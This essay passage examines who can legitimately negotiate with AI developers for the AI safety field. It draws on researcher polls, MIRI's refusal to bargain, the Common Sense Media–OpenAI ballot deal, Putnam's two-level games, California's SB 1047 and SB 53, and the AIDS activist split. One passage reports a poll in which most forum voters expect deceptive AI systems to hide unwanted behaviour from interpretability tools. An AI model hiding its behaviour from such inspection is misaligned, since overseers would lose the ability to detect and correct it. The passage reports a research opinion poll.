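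Readers of the results disagreed about whom the 59 represented. One thought the invitees accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed five schools of thought outside the one that dominated the event, including academic machine learning, Pause AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented.

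People can also mean different things by a "halt". In August 2025, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* asked readers of LessWrong, a web forum popular in the field, which policies they thought good. An immediate pause on AI had the strongest support if it was global and almost none if one country did it alone, so a negotiator who said these voters wanted a pause would need to specify a global one. Voters strongly opposed never building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. They also thought it acceptable to work on safety at AI companies, including the less careful ones. Only about 30 people voted, so the poll is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

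A version for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked people to place themselves on a line of 21 positions. The question is easy to answer and the results are easy to plot, but it cannot record that someone prefers both ends of the line to the middle. Voters with that preference make a Condorcet cycle possible.

Researchers also disagree about how much access to models would achieve. *What is the alignment community thinking*, by the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, put statements to 14 invited researchers and to forum users, who cast 1,444 votes across 15 polls, about 96 per poll. Of the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their internal workings. The invited researchers were split, averaging 0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. If the forum voters are right, even generous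 access might not reveal the most dangerous behaviour. The panel was an unusual sample, though, since one commenter counted about five of the 14 as mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital sentience.

Larger surveys can still be unrepresentative. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey emailed to 1,090 people working in AI, machine learning or AI safety. Only 10% replied, and people with strong opinions about catastrophe may have been more likely to reply. Safety researchers and other AI experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic risk, so the overall result would depend heavily on how many of each replied.

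Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the field has split in two. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, from October 2025, he divided it into people who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, and safely, and people who want nobody to race towards it. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In 2025, Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading US companies to sign a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, but none of them signed.

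If Tegmark is right, no negotiator could represent both camps on the question that matters most to them. But his readers disagreed about the camps. One feared that naming them would deepen the division, and another proposed adding a group for people who support both safety research and efforts to stop the race. A third reader called that group "fake", claiming that most people who describe themselves this way actually support racing.

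### Representing partial agreement

People who disagree about a deal may still agree about many things a negotiator could ask for. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what AI companies should do, and 51 (55%) replied. About 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and allow outside audits. The survey is old and the researchers chose whom to ask, but a negotiator could fairly safely have cited it in support of outside audits, though not to show that experts would accept a particular company's audit terms.

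Knowing why people disagree can also help a negotiator decide what to bargain for. Among the 90 researchers considering the developer's offer, 30 objected only because they doubted the developer would keep its promise. A negotiator could ask for a binding contract, with a penalty if the developer withdrew the access. If that satisfied those 30, the deal would have 60 supporters instead of 30. Wider access might win over the 30 who thought the original offer useless. So it makes sense to ask colleagues for their reasons while working out the terms, and to ask whether they accept the deal itself before claiming their support.

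Negotiators may be able to guess some of these opinions without a survey. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, were very accurate at predicting which technical approaches their colleagues considered promising. Predicting who would accept a confidential deal is harder, because people may not know whether they would accept it until they see it.

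When a cycle does occur, the negotiator can report all the counts instead of one. For example, the negotiator could say, "Most of our colleagues prefer this deal to waiting for a law, but most would rather have a halt." This endorsement is less impressive but more accurate, and it lets officials judge how much weight to give the support.

### The case for refusing to bargain with companies

Some people would object to negotiating with AI companies even if the whole field agreed on the terms. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, published on the book's website, cautions people with influence in governments against plans that involve negotiating with the companies.

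One reason Yudkowsky and Soares give is that no single company can stop the race to build superintelligence. If Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, its investors might replace him, and if he succeeded, another company or country would build superintelligence anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to coordinate a halt, which company heads would probably oppose. They reject any plan that would fail if Altman or the head of Google said no.

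They also doubt, based on public reports and private dealings up to 2025, that company executives are honest enough to make deals with. They advise policymakers who accept the danger: "don't give lab heads any sway". They make a partial exception for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whom they call the least bad option if a government really needs an executive's input. They think governments have more need of other expertise, such as how to make chips, build data centres and check whether foreign countries are complying.

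The argument is strongest against plans to stop development with the companies' consent. An evaluator who wants to examine one company's models has a smaller aim and does need that company's agreement. The embedded evaluation agreements of autumn 2026 fail Yudkowsky and Soares's test, since none of them would exist if the company had refused. That is a reason not to rely on the agreements to prevent a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to reject them in the meantime. The objection would be more serious if the agreements reassured governments that might otherwise have acted.

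People who refuse to deal with the companies can still work with governments. After the Hugging Face break-in, Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and at least six came in to ask questions, according to a report by Matt Stieb in Intelligencer that appears in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a model agreement between countries to prevent superintelligence. The agreement is more than fifty pages long, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses it.

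MIRI is also willing to plan for less than it wants. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, acknowledges that countries might prefer smaller steps that let research continue but keep the option of shutting it down later. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against this but say MIRI's team is working on proposals for governments that choose it. Even people who refuse to bargain with the companies therefore have to decide which compromises with governments they will help write.

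### Team Human's appeal to the public

The Team Human campaign also wants an agreement between governments, but it relies more on public pressure than on private briefings. It launched on 3 October 2026, led by more than 60 well-known online creators, including the science presenter Mark Rober and the animation channel Kurzgesagt, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Supporters sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

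Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track the specialised chips needed for advanced AI and control how and when companies build new systems. The US, China and other major nations would slow down together, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did. The plan does not require the companies' consent, but Team Human welcomes their support and cites both the heads of leading AI companies and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

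The creators on the campaign's page signed for different reasons. One cited the Hugging Face break-in, another wanted to protect the environment, and a third wanted to fight misinformation. This is the reverse of the discursive dilemma, because people with different beliefs reach the same conclusion. They can all support a slowdown, but a negotiator who traded part of it for stronger rules on misinformation might please the third creator and disappoint the other two.

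The campaign's most quoted figure is the more than 300 million subscriptions its creators have between them. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this is not a count of unique people or of signatures, and that followers do not automatically support the campaign. Subscribing to Rober for his squirrel experiments, for example, does not indicate a position on international chip controls.

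The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, supports the campaign and promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. It separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, though the creators received no payment for joining the campaign. As with other open letters, people who sign allow the center to deliver their names but not to negotiate the terms of a slowdown for them.

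### The cost of leaving a seat empty

If researchers stay away from a negotiation, it usually goes on without them. No independent safety group signed the White House Accord, which states that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". If evaluators take no part in those meetings, the companies will write the standards that evaluators later have to use.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, warned in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organised groups that engage with it will shape what it does. If the AI safety community won't take part in politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out".

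Refusal works only if the people who refuse are hard to replace. Suppose a developer wants an endorsement from any one of five evaluation groups. If four refuse, the developer still gets its endorsement, from the group that asked for least. If all five refuse, it gets nothing, but the groups must first agree on common terms and trust one another to keep to them. Somebody then has to tell the developer what the five would accept, so a joint refusal also needs a representative.

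Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a respected researcher does more harm by joining the negotiations than by refusing, because the researcher's presence makes a bad agreement look credible. This is sometimes true, especially if the researcher cannot publish or withdraw. But outsiders can draw the right conclusion from a refusal only if they know the reason for it. If the group doesn't explain, the developer can say that it invited independent experts and they were too busy. A group that refuses should therefore publish its reasons and, as far as it can, the terms it was offered.

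Their own advice also assumes that someone will be available to talk. They tell policymakers to consult independent researchers, outside scientists with a good record and business leaders with no stake in the race. As advisers, these people wouldn't need a mandate from the field, but officials may still quote them as its representatives.

### Whom the field leaves out

Even if the field were united and willing to bargain, it would be a small part of the population that AI affects. Transformer described a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The people AI already harms are rarely part of the field. They include graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for very low pay. Akshyae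 Singh, who grew up in India and runs a fellowship for creators who explain AI safety, asked how people in the field could know how he feels.

People inside the field have made similar complaints. Insularity was one of the mistakes experts named most often in McLean's interviews. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

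The critics also object to how the field ranks dangers. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compared two American documents that use "safety" differently. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was largely about harms such as discrimination, while a California bill, SB 1047, was about mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could meet one standard and fail the other. Wang also recalled a 2023 speech in which Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit fake photographs. For Wang, Harris's remark raised the question of whose safety the field has in mind.

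*Measuring the Machine* recounts that AI ethics researchers raised this objection after the open letters of 2023. Meredith Whittaker noted that some of the main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's statement "openly regulatory interference". According to this criticism, the field claimed to speak for humanity while lending its credibility to the companies creating the danger.

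Some people in AI safety think that a broader movement would be a mistake. The commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. He also worries that it would drop extinction risk in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds. A 2025 poll that Transformer cites supports this worry, since extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI. But the poll also supports the critics, because a negotiator who puts extinction first can't claim to be following the public's wishes if the public would set different priorities.

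### Ngo on power and legitimacy

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and keeping research secret. He didn't mean that the community's members are selfish, and he accepted that getting anything done takes some power. But outsiders find it hard to judge their motives, because someone who wanted power for its own sake would often do the same things.

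Ngo argued that societies defend themselves against attempts to gain power, even when the reasons given are good. He thought this explained some of the backlash against AI safety, including attacks on its billionaire donors and the rise of an open-source AI movement. He also expected struggles over AI to attract people who are much better at winning them than safety researchers are.

He suggested giving more weight to legitimacy, for example by informing the public and creating mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also cared more about whether decision-makers are generally competent than whether they already worry about AI. He wrote the post mainly to describe these dynamics and did not insist on one response to them. But he later added that people who think it is their job to make sure everything goes well will try to control others, and that this will probably backfire.

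His warning applies well to negotiators. A seat in talks with a developer brings influence, confidential information and a reason to keep that information secret, all of which make outsiders suspicious. A negotiator who believes the world's survival depends on the deal will also be tempted to claim more support than they have. Someone who sees the deal as one contribution among many can more easily admit that it covers only their own organisation.

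A later reviewer of the post thought that Ngo had underestimated how hard it is to avoid political conflict. The reviewer argued that American politics now polarises almost any prominent issue, so more public attention to AI safety would bring more division, however cooperatively the community behaved. The reviewer may well be right about backlash, but legitimacy also matters because people have a claim to be consulted about decisions that affect them, whether or not they would fight back.

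### Speaking for a field and speaking for the public

A negotiator can say most of what they need to say without the public's permission. Even a narrow field can truthfully say "independent evaluators think these tests are too weak", because that is a claim about evaluators. The objection that the field is too narrow applies when the negotiator says "people want this" or "this deal makes the public safe enough".

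Polls can show that the public shares some of the field's concerns. In February 2026, 63% of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties. Mowshowitz quoted polling by David Shor in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

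A negotiator can cite these numbers as evidence that a demand is popular. But answering a poll, like signing an open letter, doesn't give anyone permission to trade the demand away.

The field can also work with organisations that have members. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, brought the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI together with the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and other groups. The two unions have elected leaders, so they can speak for teachers and actors with an authority that no AI safety organisation has. The unions can't speak for everyone, but a safety group that negotiates beside them has less reason to claim to speak for everyone itself.

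Some terms affect the public directly, and even the whole field's agreement would not be enough to justify them. For example, an evaluator might accept a clause that delays publication of a dangerous finding by ninety days while people go on using the model. Even if every other evaluator considered that reasonable, the people at risk during those ninety days would have had no say. The evaluator could partly address this by insisting on the right to tell a government agency immediately.

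## What happens when one group settles and others object

A group that settles with a developer on its own can promise only its own support, so its allies may keep objecting. Whether the deal survives depends on what those allies can do to oppose it. The closest well-documented case concerns child safety advocates, who are mostly outside the AI safety community. In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families and campaigns for children's safety online, agreed with OpenAI on a California ballot measure about chatbots. Several of its allies then tried to stop the measure.

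### The vetoed bill and the rival ballot measures

The dispute goes back to Assembly Bill 1064, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote and Common Sense Media sponsored. (In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that proposes it and campaigns for it.) AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (2025). Child safety groups and the state's attorney general supported the bill. Meta and lobbyists for OpenAI opposed it, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* recounts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

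Newsom had just signed a milder bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires chatbot operators to have procedures against suicide and self-harm content, and to remind minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Common Sense Media was one of the groups that had objected to this compromise in 2025, withdrawing its support because of what it called "industry-friendly exemptions".

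After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure with stricter rules. OpenAI responded in December with its own measure, which largely repeated SB 243, according to CalMatters. Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter rules without persuading anyone to vote against them, if its own measure got more "yes" votes. Critics called the move manipulative.

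### What each side gave up

On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media dropped its proposed bans on minors using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk and on student smartphones in schools. It also gave up a private right of action, which would have let individuals sue under the measure. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* explains that the attorney general would instead enforce the merged measure, with financial penalties.

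OpenAI gave up its own measure and accepted several duties well beyond those in SB 243. Companies would have to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and report the results to the attorney general. They could not aim advertising at children, sell children's data without a parent's consent, or let a chatbot simulate a romance with a child. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also pledged $10 million to promote the measure.

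In return, OpenAI gained a trusted ally. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media appealed to the company because the group had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. OpenAI was also facing several lawsuits over suicides and delusions that plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media could offer its own endorsement without asking anyone, but the right to sue was less clearly its to trade. Parents would have held that right and used it if a chatbot harmed their child. Common Sense Media may have judged correctly that the trade was good for parents as a whole, but it still traded something that mattered mostly to other people, as the three researchers in the invented case did with their colleagues' support.

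### The complaint that Common Sense negotiated alone

In February, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California sent lawmakers a letter against the measure. Both groups had sponsored earlier technology laws. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that they argued the measure would exempt AI companies from existing protections in California law. They also objected that it covered only "severe harms", which would leave out the emotional distress a companion chatbot can cause.

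John Bennett, who directs CITED, said he was first alarmed by how the deal came about. Common Sense Media and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had been lobbying alongside them for strong laws. The tactics also puzzled him. He said advocates usually start with an extremely strong proposal and bargain from it in the legislature, but Common Sense Media had settled before that bargaining began.

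He also objected that the compromise would be hard to change. If voters approved the measure, amending it would take a two-thirds vote of the legislature, so the advocates who had been left out could not easily return with a stronger bill in a year or two. Padilla called the merger a significant breakthrough, but he too thought it would make the law unnecessarily hard to revise, and he preferred legislative hearings where the public could comment.

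Common Sense Media defended itself by saying that it had written the merged measure and that OpenAI had come to support it. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) called the text the strongest of its kind in the United States and said that competing measures would have confused voters. Steyer said he would use whatever route got protections into law. He told reporters that ideally the legislature would pass similar rules quickly, which would save the cost of a ballot campaign.

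This defence is stronger than the critics allowed. Newsom had recently vetoed the bill that Common Sense Media sponsored, and OpenAI could afford an expensive campaign. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies had spent $200 million on a successful ballot measure about gig work. A vote between rival measures might have left California with OpenAI's version, or with nothing new. But the defence doesn't explain why Common Sense Media couldn't have consulted its allies first. It might have lost the deal by taking a few days to do so, if OpenAI was in a hurry, but it would also have learned of the objections before the two organisations announced anything.

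### The measure on hold

Common Sense Media met its critics in February. The measure's backers then put it on hold and turned to the legislature, according to the San Francisco Standard. But in March a coalition of child safety, civil society and technology policy groups sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure altogether. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which signed the letter, objected that the measure limited families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). The coalition wrote that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and argued that a company with such a record "does not get to write the rules".

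Meanwhile, a new group called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking child safety organisations to endorse its policy priorities. The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder, yet neither the coalition's messages nor its website mentioned the company. Some organisations signed up without knowing who was funding it. At least two left when they found out, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. One unnamed non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin of Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, discovered OpenAI's involvement beforehand and declined to join.

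The Standard found the priorities vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the groups that left probably agreed with most of them. They objected to lending their names to OpenAI without knowing it. The coalition could still claim the support of the groups that knew of OpenAI's role and stayed, but readers of the reports would wonder how many of the other endorsements were informed. The secrecy made it harder for OpenAI to gain trust by working with child safety advocates.

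### The law that passed instead

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then took a new bill, SB 1119, through the legislature, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT coached him towards suicide. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that operators must assess risks and, in certain cases, notify parents if a child threatens self-harm. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026) adds that the law sets time limits for young users and restricts targeted advertising.

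OpenAI, which had lobbied against AB 1064 a year before, supported SB 1119. In a letter to Newsom two weeks before the signing, OpenAI (2026) welcomed the requirement for independent audits and said the bill built on measures the company had long supported, including the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It also praised the bill for preserving teenagers' access to AI and "responsible uses of memory" (memory lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations).

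| Proposal | Main terms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for minors if harmful conduct is foreseeable | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| Common Sense Media's first measure | Ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexual talk; ban on student smartphones in schools; private lawsuits | Merged in January 2026 |
| OpenAI's first measure | Suicide protocol and three-hourly reminders, much as in SB 243 | Merged in January 2026 |
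| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Age estimation, independent audits, limits on advertising and emotional manipulation; enforcement by the attorney general | On hold from early 2026 |
| SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls, crisis support, limits on time and advertising | Newsom signed it in September 2026 |

The deal therefore failed as a ballot measure, but much of its content became law. Common Sense Media can argue that this was the deal's purpose, since Steyer had said from the start that he would prefer legislation, and OpenAI could hardly oppose a bill requiring audits and age checks after publicly backing both. The critics can argue that without their letters, voters might have approved a weaker text that the legislature would have struggled to change.

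Both could be right, and the outcome doesn't show how much either contributed. Public anger about chatbots and children grew all year. In August, Meta agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement with California and other states over features the states said addicted children. Newsom, who had vetoed AB 1064, signed more than ten online safety bills on the same day as SB 1119. The legislature might have passed a similar bill even if Common Sense Media and OpenAI had never spoken.

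The case shows that people with no formal veto can stall a deal within a few weeks. CITED and its allies could do this because the deal still needed 874,641 signatures and then a majority of voters, and its backers could expect a fight for both. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator needs only those two parties to sign. When safety researchers complained about OpenAI's terms for its embedded evaluators in November 2026, the contracts were already in place, and the critics had no vote, hearing or deadline they could use to reopen them.

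### How objections can improve a bargain

Objectors can also strengthen a negotiator, as the political scientist Robert Putnam explained in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Putnam was writing about governments. A president who negotiates a treaty plays two games at once, one with the foreign government and another with the people at home who have to approve the result. Putnam called the agreements those people would approve the negotiator's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

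Suppose an AI safety team wants access to a developer's new model before release. The developer would grant up to 60 days, and the team would accept as few as 30. If the team can sign on its own, the two sides could agree on any number from 30 to 60. If they are equally skilled negotiators, they might settle on 45.

Now suppose the community has to approve the deal and would reject anything under 50 days. Possible deals now range from 50 to 60 days, and the middle is 55. The team has gained ten days because it can truthfully tell the developer that a 45-day deal would fail. But if the community insists on 70 days, there is no deal, because the developer won't go above 60, even though the team and the developer would both have been happy with 45.

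The developer's limit matters just as much, and the community usually has to guess it. Suppose it is equally likely to be 60 days or 45. A team that can sign alone, and always meets the developer halfway, would get 45 days in the first case and 37.5 in the second, an average of about 41. A team whose community demands 50 would get 55 days in the first case and no deal in the second, an average of 27.5. The demand yields more days on average only if the chance that the developer will go to 60 is above about 79%. This calculation counts no deal as zero days of access, with no further harm. If the community thinks that 40 days would achieve little beyond giving the developer an endorsement, it may be right to prefer no deal.

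Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which negotiators break a promise out of self-interest, from involuntary defection, in which they want to keep the promise but can't get it approved by the people they represent. Common Sense Media's position resembled involuntary defection. It apparently meant to campaign for the measure, but it couldn't deliver the support of the wider child safety movement, which was part of what made its endorsement valuable. A developer that has been through this may offer less to the next negotiator, or ask for proof of support before offering anything.

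Unlike the governments Putnam describes, the AI safety community has no one who must ratify what its negotiators sign. A developer therefore has little reason to care that hundreds of researchers want 50 days if the team can accept 30 without their approval. The researchers can get more days only if they make the 30-day deal less valuable to the developer, for example by telling legislators that the endorsement is one group's opinion. The team could also promise publicly not to sign for under 50 days. If it then broke the promise, it would lose some of the credibility that makes its endorsement useful to the developer.

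The objectors' demands also matter. Researchers who would accept 50 days give the developer a reason to offer 50. People who reject every deal with AI companies, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do, give it no reason to offer more, because no number of days would satisfy them. They may still affect the talks by changing what the public or the government thinks. But a negotiator who warns a developer that these people will object unless it offers more is bluffing if they would object anyway.

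### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's laws on advanced AI offer a test case in which a government made the final decision. In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, sponsored by Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The attorney general could have sued them over mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

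Wiener made concessions in August 2024, before the bill reached the governor. He removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and he narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Several of these changes followed requests from Anthropic, which then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did prominent investors and some academics. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

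Newsom also appointed experts to advise the state, and their report became the basis of a second bill, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this origin with SB 1047, on which almost every major company in Silicon Valley had taken a position. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who reveal certain dangers. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

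To get there, the bill's supporters gave up the shutdown requirement, the duty to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and finally the audits. Wiener's July 2025 draft still required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but he removed this shortly before the final votes. The experts' report had argued for more outside assessment of AI models, so the audits had some support beyond the bill's sponsors.

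The sponsors didn't make that decision. Wiener controlled the text as its author, the legislature had to pass it, and Newsom could veto it again. The sponsors could advise Wiener, but their main choice was whether to keep supporting what was left. Encode and Economic Security California Action kept supporting it, and the Secure AI Project joined them as a sponsor. In Putnam's terms, Newsom's win-set was small and his first veto had shown everyone roughly where it lay, so demanding all of SB 1047 would have been like asking for 70 days.

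Most public opposition to SB 53 came from industry, even after the concessions. Trade groups argued against separate state rules, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Some people in AI safety regretted the loss of the audits, but they didn't campaign against the bill as CITED had against the Common Sense Media deal.

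One likely reason is that they could follow the bill as it changed, since each version was public, and anyone could write to the legislature about it. They could also seek stronger rules later, because an ordinary majority can amend SB 53. By 2025 Congress had considered blocking state AI laws altogether, which made a modest law look better than a long wait for a strong one.

The history doesn't show that the supporters got the best terms available. Newsom might have signed a bill with audits starting in 2030, but nobody outside his office can know. A year later he signed SB 1119, which included independent audits that OpenAI supported. That weakens the argument that audits were unacceptable to him in principle. But auditing a chatbot for risks to children differs from auditing a developer's precautions against catastrophe, and public opinion had shifted by then.

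Evaluators probably lost the most from the missing clause. When METR, Apollo Research and others negotiated access with Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026, they couldn't cite a California law requiring developers to admit independent auditors. The audits in SB 1047 would have checked only whether developers followed the law and their own protocols, which is much narrower than embedded evaluation. But an evaluator can more easily refuse poor terms when the developer has to hire someone.

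### Whether radicals help moderates

Campaigners often claim that people who demand more, or behave more disruptively, make moderate negotiators look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, and it can also hurt moderates if the public blames the whole movement for what its radicals do. Herbert Haines, who popularised the term in the 1980s, found that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent. But much else changed in those years, so the increase may have had other causes.

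Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea directly in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the other group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence.

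Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more. A group with radical aims but ordinary, peaceful methods did not make the moderates more popular.

This weakens a common argument in AI safety, that calls for a halt to development make evaluators' requests for access look modest. Most people who want a halt use moderate tactics: they write books, lobby politicians and hold lawful protests. In the experiments, radical aims pursued through moderate tactics didn't help the moderates. The tactics that did help could injure people, and most people in AI safety reject them. In other experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced public support for the movements that used them, so the radicals may lose support even if the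 moderates benefit.

The experiments also measured how much members of the public supported a group after reading short descriptions of it, not whether a company or government offered the group better terms, which is what a negotiator needs to know. An executive who has dealt with METR for years already knows how it differs from protesters outside the office, and may hardly react to the contrast. But the same executive might still fear that refusing METR would push legislators towards the protesters' demands. This is the kind of bargaining effect Putnam described, and it could occur even if the protesters did not make METR more popular.

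The experiments also don't cover a dispute over a deal. CITED attacked a particular agreement and the way Common Sense Media had reached it. Its tactics were not radical, and neither were its aims by the standards of the child safety movement. People who read such an attack also learn something about the negotiator, so there is less reason to expect the negotiator to benefit from the comparison.

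### The AIDS movement's quarrel over meeting officials

AIDS activists in the United States faced the same choice between protest and negotiation over several years and eventually split over it, as the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996). ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in 1987 and made its decisions at large open meetings. Its members blockaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in October 1988 and protested at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990, demanding faster access to experimental drugs and a say in research.

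The New York group's Treatment and Data Committee pursued the same goals by learning the science. Members with no medical training studied virology and clinical trial design until researchers took their criticisms seriously. They persuaded officials to let some patients take promising drugs outside the trials. By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees that planned federally funded AIDS research.

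ACT UP was extremely open, but Epstein describes a growing gap in knowledge between its treatment specialists and its other members. Some members feared that officials were winning over the activists who met with them. The specialists were also mostly white, middle-class gay men, while many of their critics were women and people of colour who wanted more attention paid to who was left out of trials and who could get treatment at all.

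In 1991 some members proposed that ACT UP stop meeting government officials for six months. Supporters thought the pause would keep officials from using the meetings to divide the movement. The treatment activists, many of whom had HIV, thought six months was a long time to stay out of decisions about drugs they might need to survive. The proposal didn't pass, but the argument continued. In January 1992 some leading treatment activists left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which chose its own members and could speak to anyone without an ACT UP vote.

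TAG could now act quickly. Within months it published a detailed critique of federal AIDS research, and Congress soon strengthened the office that coordinated that research, as TAG had urged. ACT UP continued to protest, but it lost many of the people who could turn its demands into proposals that scientists would discuss.

Because of the split, officials also heard contradictory advice from people who all called themselves AIDS activists. In 1994, TAG urged the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of HIV drugs, because it wanted a large trial that would show whether the drug kept people alive. Other treatment activists, including Martin Delaney of Project Inform in San Francisco, were appalled. The movement had spent years demanding faster approval, and some patients had no time to wait for a better trial. The FDA gave the drug accelerated approval in December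 1995. By then, officials could not reasonably treat either position as the view of AIDS activists as a whole.

The history doesn't establish that protest won access and TAG's negotiators then did the useful work. Many of TAG's founders had taken part in the protests, so the effects of outsiders and insiders can't be separated. ACT UP was also losing members to illness, death and exhaustion when TAG left, and might have declined even if TAG had stayed.

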